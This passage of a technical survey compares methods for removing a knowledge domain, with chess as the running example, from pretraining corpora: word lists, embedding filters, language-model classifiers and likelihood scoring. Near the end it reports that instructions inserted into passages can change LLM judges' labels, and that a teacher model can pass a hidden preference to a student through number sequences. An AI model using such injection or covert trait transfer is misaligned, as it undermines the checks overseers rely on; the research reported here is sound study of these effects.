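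C contains no words or names to find, but a pattern search could find it because it has a very regular form, with a number and a full stop followed by a letter from a to h and a digit from 1 to 8. Such a pattern is easy to add to a keyword filter and would find millions of recorded games, though it might also match some lists of part numbers. This works because chess has a formal notation. No similar pattern would find D, since people can describe a resignation in many different ways.

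The tutorial in E may not contain the full names of the pieces, because programmers usually shorten them to single letters, which no list could reasonably include. Adding "minimax" to the list would catch the tutorial, but it would also catch lessons on programming noughts and crosses, which should be kept under the rulebook.

F is the easiest miss to fix. Wikidata gives each entry one identifier and stores its name in many languages, so an experimenter can translate much of the list automatically. But translation isn't enough for languages whose words change endings. The Russian for "chess" is *shakhmaty*, but after some prepositions it becomes *shakhmat* or *shakhmatam*, and a search for the dictionary form would miss both. For these languages, the experimenter also needs to search for word stems or use software that reduces each word to its dictionary form.

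B and G are false alarms because a word list matches words regardless of their meaning. A linker does better on G, where most of the names belong to popes and cities. Some linkers also handle common nouns, and one of these could use the context to link the "king" in D to the chess piece. It could also wrongly link the "stalemate" in B to the chess rule, the same error the broad list makes.

### What blocklists remove by mistake

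False alarms are rarely spread evenly over a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on samples of English web pages. The filters were meant to improve quality or remove offensive content rather than a field of knowledge, but two were word lists that worked like a list of chess terms. To see whom the filters affected, Stranisci and Hardmeier linked names in the pages to Wikidata entries that record each person's gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people.

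The first list, used to clean the C4 corpus, removed sentences containing 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Among people from postcolonial countries and minorities, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. The words it matched most often were about sex. The second list, a collection of hate speech terms, removed less than 1% in every group. Its five most frequent matches include "married to" and "of white", phrases that appear in ordinary biographies and restaurant menus.

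Some of this removal was intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and offensive-language classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't report how many of the removed sentences were harmful, so their percentages measure a side effect of filtering, not a false-alarm rate. Their linker missed people mentioned only by a pronoun or a nationality, and Wikidata has more entries for men and for Westerners. But these gaps are unlikely to explain why the same list removed women's mentions at nearly twice the rate of men's.

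A broad chess list would remove church history in the same uneven way, and the comparison with the twin model would include that loss.

O'Brien and colleagues found similar clusters among the documents they removed. Their examples include a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about how to protect code from copying. The list had flagged each of these, and a trained classifier then failed to clear them on review. The pandemic often caused false alarms, even though the instructions for extracting terms had excluded the most common pandemic-related words.

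### Why it comes first

The main reason to use a word list, despite its many errors in both directions, is that it takes little computation. One list cleared almost 92% of the documents in O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus without a graphics processor, so a slower and more accurate method would have had to review only the remaining 8%.

A word list is also easy to inspect. A chess expert could read a list of 6,178 entries in a day or two and strike out the bad ones. When the filter removes a document by mistake, developers can see which terms were responsible, whereas a classifier gives only a score. Deleting one term may correct thousands of similar mistakes. Outsiders can check a list too, if they can get it, but Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers don't release their filtering scripts.

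Finally, a word list finds every occurrence of the terms on it. A classifier might give a low score to a long biography of a physicist that mentions the Sicilian Defence once, because hardly any of the text is about chess. A string search will find the phrase if the list includes both the British spelling, "Defence", and the American one, "Defense". However, the rule that a document needs two hits would leave the biography in the corpus. An experimenter who needs to be certain that a term never appears in the training text can put it on a separate, shorter list for which one hit is enough.

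## Embedding-based semantic filters

An embedding filter compares the meaning of each passage with examples of the target domain, known as *seeds*, and flags the passages that resemble them. Unlike a word list, it can find text that conveys the domain without using any listed word. It is good at catching rewritten and translated text but often misses a brief mention in a long document.

### From text to similarity scores

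The filter first splits each document into passages of perhaps 200 words. A neural network called an *encoder* then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers usually train encoders on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, so that related texts get more similar vectors than unrelated ones.

A vector works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and *cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows line up:

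$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. The filter computes this score between the embeddings of each passage and each seed, and flags a passage whose score exceeds the threshold.

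A similarity threshold that works for one encoder and one kind of text may not work for another. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to exam questions, and even the best matches scored only about 0.5. An experimenter therefore has to read some passages at different scores before choosing a threshold.

### Three ways to use the seeds

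With many seeds, the filter needs a rule for turning many similarities into one score. Let $x$ be the passage's vector, $s_1,\dots,s_K$ the seeds' vectors and $\bar s$ their average, with $x$ and each seed scaled to length 1. Three common rules are:

$$\text{average seed: } \frac{x\cdot\bar s}{\|\bar s\|}\qquad \text{nearest seed: } \max_i\, x\cdot s_i\qquad \text{linear classifier: } w\cdot x+b$$

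The average works badly when the domain has several distinct parts. Suppose there are two seeds, a guide to chess openings at (1, 0) and a story about a chess club at (0, 1). A passage identical to the guide has a similarity of 0.71 to their average. A passage halfway between the seeds scores 1, although its similarity to each seed is 0.71. The rule therefore ranks texts that are a little like everything in the domain above clear examples of one part of it. The nearest-seed rule scores the copy of the guide at 1 and the halfway passage at 0.71.

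*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared these two rules by training seven-billion-parameter models on the text each rule selected. The seeds were example questions from ten standard tests. Models averaged 62.2% on the tests when each question served as a separate seed, 58.3% when all the questions were averaged into one, and 56.0% with no filtering. *OPUS* (2026), another method for choosing pretraining text, also scores each document by its closest match. Both methods select text to keep, so they need good matches at the top of the ranking. An ablation also needs the low-ranked documents, which it keeps, to contain few traces of the domain, and these experiments didn't measure that.

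A linear classifier needs examples of text to keep as well as seeds. It learns a weight $w_i$ for each number in the vector, and a constant $b$, from both sets. The average-seed rule also multiplies each number by a fixed weight, but derives the weights from the seeds alone. A classifier trained on shogi manuals labelled "keep" can give little weight to features the two games share and more to features that distinguish them.

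Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, compared the nearest-seed rule with a small neural network, which is somewhat more flexible than a linear classifier. Both used the same vectors to find well-structured, informative web pages. Across a range of tests, models trained on the network's selections had average ranks (lower is better) of 4.35 and 6.11, depending on the seed collection. Models trained on the nearest-seed rule's selections had average ranks of 8.10 and 8.79, about the same as the 8.72 for unfiltered text. The gap would probably be smaller for chess, because a page that closely resembles a chess guide is probably about chess or a related subject. Resemblance to one well-written page is weak evidence of quality, since good writing can be about anything.

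### Rewritten and translated text

The best evidence that embeddings catch what word matching misses comes from research on test questions that leak into training data. Developers usually look for such leaks by searching for shared runs of words. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, gave an early demonstration of how easily rewriting defeats this search. They took questions on algebra, sociology and US history from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and had a language model reword them or translate them into Chinese. Each detection method then had to tell 100 pairs of original and rewritten questions from 100 random pairs. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1:

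| Method | Subject | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | Algebra | 0 | 0 |
| | Sociology | 0 | 0 |
| | US history | 0 | 0 |
| English encoder | Algebra | 0.985 | 0.179 |
| | Sociology | 0.985 | 0.020 |
| | US history | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual encoder | Algebra | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| | Sociology | 0.985 | 1 |
| | US history | 0.111 | 0.985 |

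The zeros for word matching partly reflect the rewriting procedure, which rephrased a question again whenever an overlap check still matched it. They show that a text can keep its meaning and escape a word search, but they don't measure how often this happens on the web.

The multilingual encoder did well except on reworded history questions, where its score of 0.111 means it found at most about 12 of the 100 rewritten pairs. Both encoders used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, but Yang and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every subject. A threshold of 0.8 may work for algebra but will miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 will flag many unrelated algebra questions because they resemble one another so much. A chess filter may also need different thresholds for game records and club news.

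Models learn a lot from texts that word matching misses. Llama 2 13B scored 54.8% on MMLU before further training. It scored 85.9% after Yang and colleagues trained it on reworded questions and answers, and 80.9% after they trained it on Chinese translations. The model was trained on this material 16 times, far more than it would be on a typical web page, but the result supports the decision to remove specimen F, the Russian newsletter.

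Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for rewritten test questions in the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They embedded 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training text, found the closest matches to each test question, and had a language model judge whether learning to solve the match would be enough to solve the question. They found at least one such *semantic duplicate* for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces.

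The standard methods for removing test questions caught very few of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. One of these methods, an embedding filter with a code encoder and a threshold of 0.8, removed only 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates. Embeddings helped Spiesberger and colleagues because they examined matches from the top 0.1% of similarity scores, most of them well below 0.8, and had a model read both texts and decide whether they were duplicates. Even above 0.8, only 60–85% of the matches were duplicates. Recall is unknown because nobody examined the pairs outside the top 0.1%.

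A multilingual encoder can use English seeds to find text in other languages because it gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses such vectors and machine translation to extend English quality filters to other languages. How well this works for distant languages is less certain. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically measured how well a classifier transfers between language families. Messmer and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their 20 languages. The simplest precaution for a chess filter is to include seeds in every major language of the corpus.

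### Passing mentions

Long documents dilute short traces. Suppose a physicist's biography has twenty passages, one of them about her chess. That passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the nearest seed and each of the others has 0.1. The average is

$$\frac{0.8+19\times 0.1}{20}=0.135$$

If the filter averages the twenty vectors to get one for the document, it must also rescale the result to length 1, because the average of vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than the vectors it averages. How much this raises the score depends on how similar the passages are. If the nineteen physics passages have a similarity of 0.6 to one another and 0.1 to the chess passage, the score rises to about 0.18. The same biography without the chess passage would score about 0.13, so no sensible threshold would separate the two versions.

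The filter can avoid this problem by scoring each passage separately and flagging the document if any passage exceeds the threshold, since the chess passage keeps its score of 0.8. But this makes the filter more likely to wrongly flag long documents. If it wrongly flags one passage in 200, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag nearly 10% of twenty-passage documents. Splitting also doesn't help when the mention is a single sentence, because the rest of the passage still dilutes it.

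Some systems embed only part of each document. Messmer and colleagues embedded the first 512 tokens, assuming that these represent the whole. That assumption is reasonable for judging quality, but a filter built this way would miss a chess anecdote on the third page.

Fixed-length vectors also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a search that returns the $k$ documents closest to a query out of $n$. They ask how many numbers, $d$, each vector needs if every possible set of $k$ documents is to be the result of some query. They also require every returned document to score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every other document. Two queries that return different sets must then lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside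 one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing the volumes gives

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

For a million documents, $k=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.1$, each vector needs at least 3,296 dimensions. Most encoders for web-scale search use fewer than 1,000, and the largest research encoders use about 4,096.

This doesn't rule out a chess filter, which has to pick out only one particular set of documents and can use thousands of seeds. The theorem also doesn't cover searches that are allowed some mistakes. But it means that an encoder can't represent every boundary a rulebook might set, and Weller and colleagues can't say in advance which boundaries will fail.

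Their experiment is more directly relevant to passing mentions. They wrote 50,000 short profiles, each listing up to about 50 things a person likes, and searched them with questions such as "who likes apples?", each of which had only two correct profiles. The best encoders struggled to put even 20% of the correct profiles among the first 100 results, while BM25, a standard keyword search, was almost perfect. A profile that mentions apples among dozens of other things is much like a biography that mentions chess once. In a smaller version with 46 profiles, Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things with synonyms. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the encoders, and most encoders did better than BM25. An experimenter who wants to catch both passing mentions and paraphrases therefore has good reason to use both kinds of filter.

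### Neighbouring fields and the choice of seeds

Shogi manuals are likely to be the most common false alarms in a chess filter. Like chess books, they discuss openings, sacrifices and attacks on a king, so their vectors will be close to the seeds. Under the rulebook, they should be kept, but the nearest-seed rule can't take that into account. An experimenter can add a second set of seeds for text to keep, and flag a passage only if it is closer to its nearest chess seed than to its nearest "keep" seed. A linear classifier does much the same with labelled examples. Both methods require someone to think of shogi beforehand or find it among the flagged texts.

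A text can also resemble the target without teaching the same thing. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the texts closest to three sets of test questions, excluding semantic duplicates. Accuracy barely changed on MBPP and on a set of murder mysteries. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it fell from 36.9% to 22.9%, although most of the close matches were easier puzzles of the same type. Similar texts may matter more in an ablation, because knowledge of a domain is broader than the ability to solve particular questions. Still, high similarity is weak evidence that removing a text will remove the target knowledge.

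The filter also finds only text like its seeds. When *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* took its seeds from MMLU, the resulting model scored 53.0% on MMLU, compared with 28.7% when the seeds came from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Messmer and colleagues had a similar problem with a collection of exam questions whose German portion was mostly about driving licences. Models trained on text selected with that collection alone did worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

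Adding more seeds of the same kind may make little difference. Messmer and colleagues varied the number of seeds between 1,024 and 16,384 and saw no significant change in the highest-scoring documents. Someone removing chess from a corpus would do better to add different kinds of text, such as bare game records, fiction, program code, newsletters and forum arguments. If they later find chess text in the kept documents, they can also use it as a seed to help the filter find similar text.

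### The seven specimens

The outcomes below are predictions based on how encoders work, and nobody has measured them. They assume a multilingual encoder, separate scores for each passage and the nearest-seed rule. The seeds are opening guides, tournament reports and articles about chess programs, all in English.

| Specimen | Right decision | Expected outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: opening guide | Remove | Flags | It closely matches the seeds |
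| B: budget "stalemate" | Usually keep | Keeps | The passage is about politics |
| C: record of moves | Remove | Uncertain | It contains almost no ordinary language |
| D: man tips over his king | Remove | Probably misses | None of the seeds is fiction |
| E: minimax tutorial | Remove, or cut the values | Probably flags | Articles on chess programs explain the same method |
| F: Russian newsletter | Remove | Flags | Its vector resembles those of English chess reports |
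| G: church history | Keep | Keeps | The passage is about the church |

The careful word list found only A among the five traces. This filter should find A, E and F, and perhaps C, without flagging B or G. It can distinguish a bishop in a cathedral from one on a chessboard because the encoder uses the surrounding words.

The result for E is partly luck, because the filter would flag the tutorial for its subject and has no particular way to detect the five piece values. It would probably also flag a similar lesson about noughts and crosses, which should stay in the corpus.

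Seeds made of bare game records would probably catch C, if the filter scores texts that short. Spiesberger and colleagues left out passages of fewer than 50 tokens, which would exclude C. D would still be hard to catch even with some chess fiction among the seeds, because the passage is mostly about a man and his disappointment. A threshold low enough to catch it would also bring in stories about people playing cards or draughts.

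### Cost, and use in published ablations

Most of the computation goes into making the vectors. Messmer and colleagues needed about 4,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to embed their 20 languages, compared with 1,100 hours to train one of their billion-parameter models. With a much larger encoder, Spiesberger and colleagues took about two days on eight H100s to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for each model would take very roughly 140 H100-days to embed, about a fifth of the processor time needed to train the model.

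Comparing the vectors takes little compute by contrast. Split into passages of 250 tokens, that corpus would have 2.2 billion vectors. Checking each against 8,192 seeds takes about 18 trillion comparisons, which a single graphics processor could do within hours.

The comparisons take a lot of compute when there are millions of seeds, or when someone repeatedly searches the whole corpus for neighbours of newly found traces. *Approximate nearest-neighbour search* reduces the computation by organising the vectors in advance, often into clusters. If 2.2 billion passages are sorted into 50,000 clusters of about 44,000 each, a search can compare the seed with the 50,000 cluster centres and then examine only the closest 50 clusters, which hold about 2.2 million passages. It may miss a close match in another cluster, which lowers recall. Such searches also usually return a fixed number of results.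 If each of 10,000 seeds returns 1,000 passages, the filter can flag at most 10 million, however many traces the corpus contains.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* scores a sample of 10 million documents instead of embedding its whole corpus of more than ten billion. It then trains a simple, fast classifier on the sample to predict which of the other documents would rank in the top tenth. The classifier was right about 75% of the time, which was good enough for choosing useful training text but would leave many documents from the target domain in the corpus if used for ablation.

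Neither of the main domain ablations discussed so far has a separate embedding stage. O'Brien and colleagues use a word list followed by a trained classifier, and Rathi and Radford start with trained classifiers. The closest example is *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which filters harmful text rather than a field of knowledge. It scores each document with both an embedding-based classifier and a language model, then keeps the higher score so that it misses less harmful text.

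Cost may be part of the reason, but the availability of labelled examples is probably a bigger part. A team with enough labelled examples to train a classifier on vectors can also train one that reads the whole text, which avoids reducing each passage to a single vector. Seed texts are most useful before those labels exist, when an experimenter has a few hundred chess texts and needs to find more for people to label.

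## Model-based relevance scoring

A language model can be given a passage together with the rulebook and classify whether the rules cover it. An embedding filter can't do this, because its encoder turns each passage into a vector without using the rules. Classifying a passage with a language model takes much more computation than embedding it, so usually a large model labels a sample of documents and a small model trained on those labels scores the rest.

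### What reading the passage adds

A large model instructed to remove chess but keep shogi can apply the exception without the labelled shogi manuals that an embedding filter needs.

A model can also use context to determine what a word means. For example, "virus" usually has a medical meaning in a report on an outbreak and a computing meaning in a report on a hacked bank. Embeddings capture some of this context too, but they dilute the signal from a single revealing sentence.

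A model can judge whether a text teaches something or only mentions it. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of two sentences containing the word "pathogen". One introduces instructions for making a pathogen, and the other advises people to cover their cough. A word list flags both, but a classifier should remove only the first.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built a similar distinction into a filter for harmful web pages. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to separate pages that promote something harmful from pages, such as news reports or medical advice, that discuss it. On 491 expert-labelled pages, GPT-4o found the harmful ones with 87% precision and 79% recall. Perspective API, an older tool that scores text for toxicity, had 80% precision and 51% recall.

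A chess filter would need a different question, because a model can learn the Sicilian Defence just as well from an article attacking it as from one recommending it. The question's wording strongly affects which documents are flagged. Rathi and Radford asked whether a document was focused on medicine, so passing mentions didn't count, while O'Brien and colleagues told their model to count borderline texts as target knowledge.

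Instructions that work with one model may fail with another. Mendu and colleagues refined their instructions on GPT-4o and expected Gemini 2 Flash and Gemma 2 27B to do worse with them. Recall was 55% with Gemini and 23% with Gemma. Anyone who switches models therefore has to test the instructions again.

### Labelling with a large model, scanning with a small one

A model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations for each token it reads. For Llama 3.3 70B to read the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models, it would need

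$$2\times(70\times10^{9})\times(550\times10^{9})\approx 7.7\times10^{22}$$

operations. That is about two and a half times the $3.1\times10^{22}$ operations they estimate for training one of the models.

*Distillation* avoids most of this work by training a small model to reproduce a large model's judgements. The large model first labels a sample of documents. The experimenter then takes a small encoder and adds an output layer that produces one number, $z$, for each text. A standard function converts this number into a score between 0 and 1:

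$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the score moves towards 1 for texts labelled as traces and towards 0 for the others. The small model then scores the corpus.

A random sample contains few examples of a rare domain. If one document in a thousand is about chess, a random sample of 100,000 would include only about 100 chess documents. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label web pages that their word list had already flagged. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label three million pages, then discarded most of the harmless ones and used the remaining pages, about 258,000, to train and test a model with 149 million parameters.

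O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive filtering setup used 0.83% as much computation as training a model. They spent about two thirds of that computation labelling and rewriting examples with Llama models, but used no large language model in the main filtering run.

### A classifier for biology

The small model in that run was a version of ModernBERT-Large, an encoder that reads up to 8,192 tokens at once. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents:

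| Source | Target knowledge | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and other texts from labelled collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The labelled collections consisted almost entirely of scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained only on these would do badly on the web, so they added the web pages and the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. They kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, because otherwise the classifier could have scored well on the test by recognising papers it had already seen in another form.

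When a document is too long for the encoder, the filter divides it into chunks and uses the highest chunk score, for the same reason that an embedding filter should score passages separately. But the average document in the main corpus has about 1,200 tokens, so most documents fit into a single chunk. Even a 6,000-token biography would fit into one, so the filter would score a paragraph on chess together with the rest of the biography.

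O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, far below the usual 0.5. The effect is clearest in the annealing data, the 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text used in the last stage of training. The word list flagged 9.36% of these documents, and the classifier then scored the flagged ones. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of all annealing documents, or about 1.8 million. A threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%, or about 4.4 million, which is about 2.6 million more.

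At 0.5, the classifier seems to have reproduced Llama's judgement fairly well. It removed 0.94% of the documents in the main corpus, or about 11% of those the word list had flagged, and Llama had labelled about 11% of its sample of flagged pages as target knowledge. The two models might still choose different documents, but the matching rates suggest that the lower threshold, 0.0105, removes many texts that Llama would have kept. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred removing too much to missing target knowledge. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page describing the trained models, the model filtered at 0.5 averaged 33.7% on two tests of the target knowledge, compared with 30.5% at 0.0105 and 39.7% without filtering.

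### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of finding text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that it could be removed before training.

| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads it with written rules | Too high for the whole corpus |
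| Fine-tuned classifier | A much smaller language model, trained on labelled examples, reads it | Low enough for the whole corpus |
| Holdout loss | Two versions of a model predict its text, one of them specialised in harmful material | High |
| FastText | A simple classifier combines learned values for words and word pairs | Far below that of the small model |
| Named entities | A string search measures how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

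They scored all of these except the named-entity search by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The example filter in the first section has 90% recall and 18% precision, so its F1 is 0.30.

The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier to scan the corpus because it cost less. An F1 of 0.94 can mean 90% recall with 98% precision, or the reverse. A developer might accept either, but someone testing whether a model can form a concept it wasn't taught would much prefer the higher recall.

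The test documents were also artificial, because Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents and generated their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of it trained to be helpful without refusing wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. Telling these two sets apart is probably easier than judging a long forum thread that drifts between subjects.

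They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus, with the same number of examples in each. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction relative to chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

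Each score has a reported margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could reasonably be from 25% to 41%. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly. The experiment shows that a small classifier can remove part of a capability with little loss of others, but about two thirds of the advantage over guessing remained. The unfiltered model had little of this capability to begin with, which makes it harder to tell how good the filter was.

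The prompted classifier was less useful on the real corpus than its F1 suggested. When Chen and colleagues used it as a second step after the fine-tuned classifier, the resulting models did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without any filter. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that labelled examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than written instructions do. They also read samples of the flagged text and found it matched what they wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision, but the samples didn't include documents the classifier missed.

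### Scoring by likelihood

A language model can also score documents without giving a verdict on them, through the probabilities it assigns to text. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used this early method to remove hate speech and similar material. They wrote short *trigger phrases* that expressed the views they wanted to remove. For each document $d$, they appended each phrase $t$ to an excerpt from the beginning and measured how probable the phrase was as a continuation:

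$$\text{score}(d)=\max_t\,\log p(t\mid d)$$

A phrase such as "Black should now attack the centre" is a more likely continuation of an article on chess openings than of a recipe. The method therefore needs only a few well-chosen sentences instead of thousands of labels, but it also needs a model that has already learned the domain. Ngo and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the unfiltered corpus, because models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find the right text. In an ablation, the twin model could score the documents.

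With a threshold of −4.0, the filter removed 3.7% of the corpus, after a word list had already removed some text. Eleven people checked a sample of documents and judged 9.43% of those proposed for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of those proposed for keeping. The scores clearly carried information, but the filter had low precision. It also probably had modest recall. If the documents proposed for removal were the highest-scoring tenth of the corpus, as the description suggests, that tenth contained

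$$\frac{0.1\times 9.43}{0.1\times 9.43+0.9\times 0.66}\approx 61\%$$

of the harmful documents.

The method also ignored harmful text further down a page, because the excerpt and phrase together could have at most 384 tokens. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the corpus contained so much news. The filter also flagged texts that argued against the views in the phrases. This error would do no harm in a chess ablation, which has to remove arguments against an opening too.

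The holdout-loss method that Chen and colleagues tested measures how well models predict the document itself rather than a phrase after it. If a model specialised in the target domain predicts a document much better than the original model does, the document probably belongs to the domain. Neither method can apply an exception such as "keep shogi" unless someone adds phrases or examples for it.

### When traces are rare

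A classifier with an excellent F1 can still remove mostly the wrong documents. Suppose a chess classifier flags 95% of chess texts and 2% of other texts. On a test set that is half chess, its precision is 98% and its F1 is 0.96. In a corpus where one document in 1,000 is about chess, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged document is a trace:

$$P(\text{trace}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.02\times0.999}\approx 4.5\%$$

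In a corpus of 400 million documents, the classifier would correctly remove 380,000 chess texts and miss 20,000. It would also remove almost eight million documents about other things. A developer might accept losing 2% of the corpus, but the loss would badly distort a measurement of what chess text contributes. To reach even 50% precision at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 non-chess documents.

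Scores also become misleading when traces are rarer in the corpus than in the test set. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are traces. If it is calibrated on a test set that is half chess, a text that scores 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being a trace. In a corpus where about one text in 1,000 is a trace, the odds for a text with the same score are about 9 to 1,000, a probability below 1%. The experimenter can correct for this by estimating how common traces are in the corpus, but this works only if the test texts are otherwise like those in the corpus.

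When a filter that uses less compute first flags documents for the classifier, traces of the domain are less rare among the documents the classifier scores. The remaining false alarms are harder to clear, however, because the first filter did not flag the documents that look least like the domain.

Models that follow written instructions may not provide useful scores. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four models with three to eight billion parameters whether passages were relevant to search queries, and compared the answers with human labels. The models wrongly called 19–45% of passages relevant and wrongly called 2–11% irrelevant. Their average confidence in yes-or-no answers was above 95%, even when the answers were wrong. Lowering a threshold works only if wrong answers tend to have less extreme scores than correct ones, and here they hardly did.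 Larger models may be better calibrated, but an experimenter should check this before relying on their confidence.

### Inherited errors and unfamiliar text

A small classifier trained on a large model's labels also learns the large model's mistakes. Mendu and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused pages that reported hateful or violent acts with pages that promoted them. Their small classifier made the same mistake, which accounted for most of its false positives.

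Such mistakes may also not show up in the small model's scores. Its recall of 81% comes from a test set that GPT-4o labelled, so it measures agreement with GPT-4o. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages that experts considered harmful. If the small model finds 81% of those, it finds about 64% of the harmful pages, plus any it catches that GPT-4o missed. For hate and violence, the corresponding figures are 61% and 44%, which would give about 27%. These are rough estimates because the two test sets contain different pages, but they show why people need to label at least one test set.

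Instructions to a model can also bias its labels. O'Brien and colleagues told Llama to lean towards the target label for technical text about COVID. This may partly explain why their classifier removed news stories about the pandemic, although the instruction covered only technical text.

It is less clear whether large models depend too much on individual words. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that many models call a passage relevant when it contains the words of the query, even if the rest is random words. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found no strong link between such words and false alarms. The first result comes partly from passages designed to deceive the models, so it may not generalize well to ordinary web pages. If the effect is common, a large model will make some of the same mistakes as a word list, such as flagging a church history because it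 mentions bishops and knights. The 2025 paper also changed models' labels by inserting instructions into the passage, and web pages can contain such instructions too.

Classifiers also make mistakes on kinds of text that their training examples don't cover. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only on English, and suggest that this caused false alarms among the translation exercises in the annealing data. Most of the removed StackExchange documents they read also looked like false alarms. Missed traces are harder to notice because they stay in the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi, who used a classifier to select medical text, point out that high-scoring documents don't necessarily cover the whole domain. A chess classifier trained on guides and tournament reports could give all of them high scores and never flag a short story about chess.

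### Influence without a visible topic

Some training text affects a model in ways that no reader could infer from its subject. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from unrelated text that another model generated. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained a "teacher" model to prefer a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on a filtered set of these sequences, and the student became more likely to name the same animal.

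The effect was strongest when teacher and student started as copies of the same model. In 97% of these runs, the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Part of the signal was in how often each number occurred. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5–36% in another.

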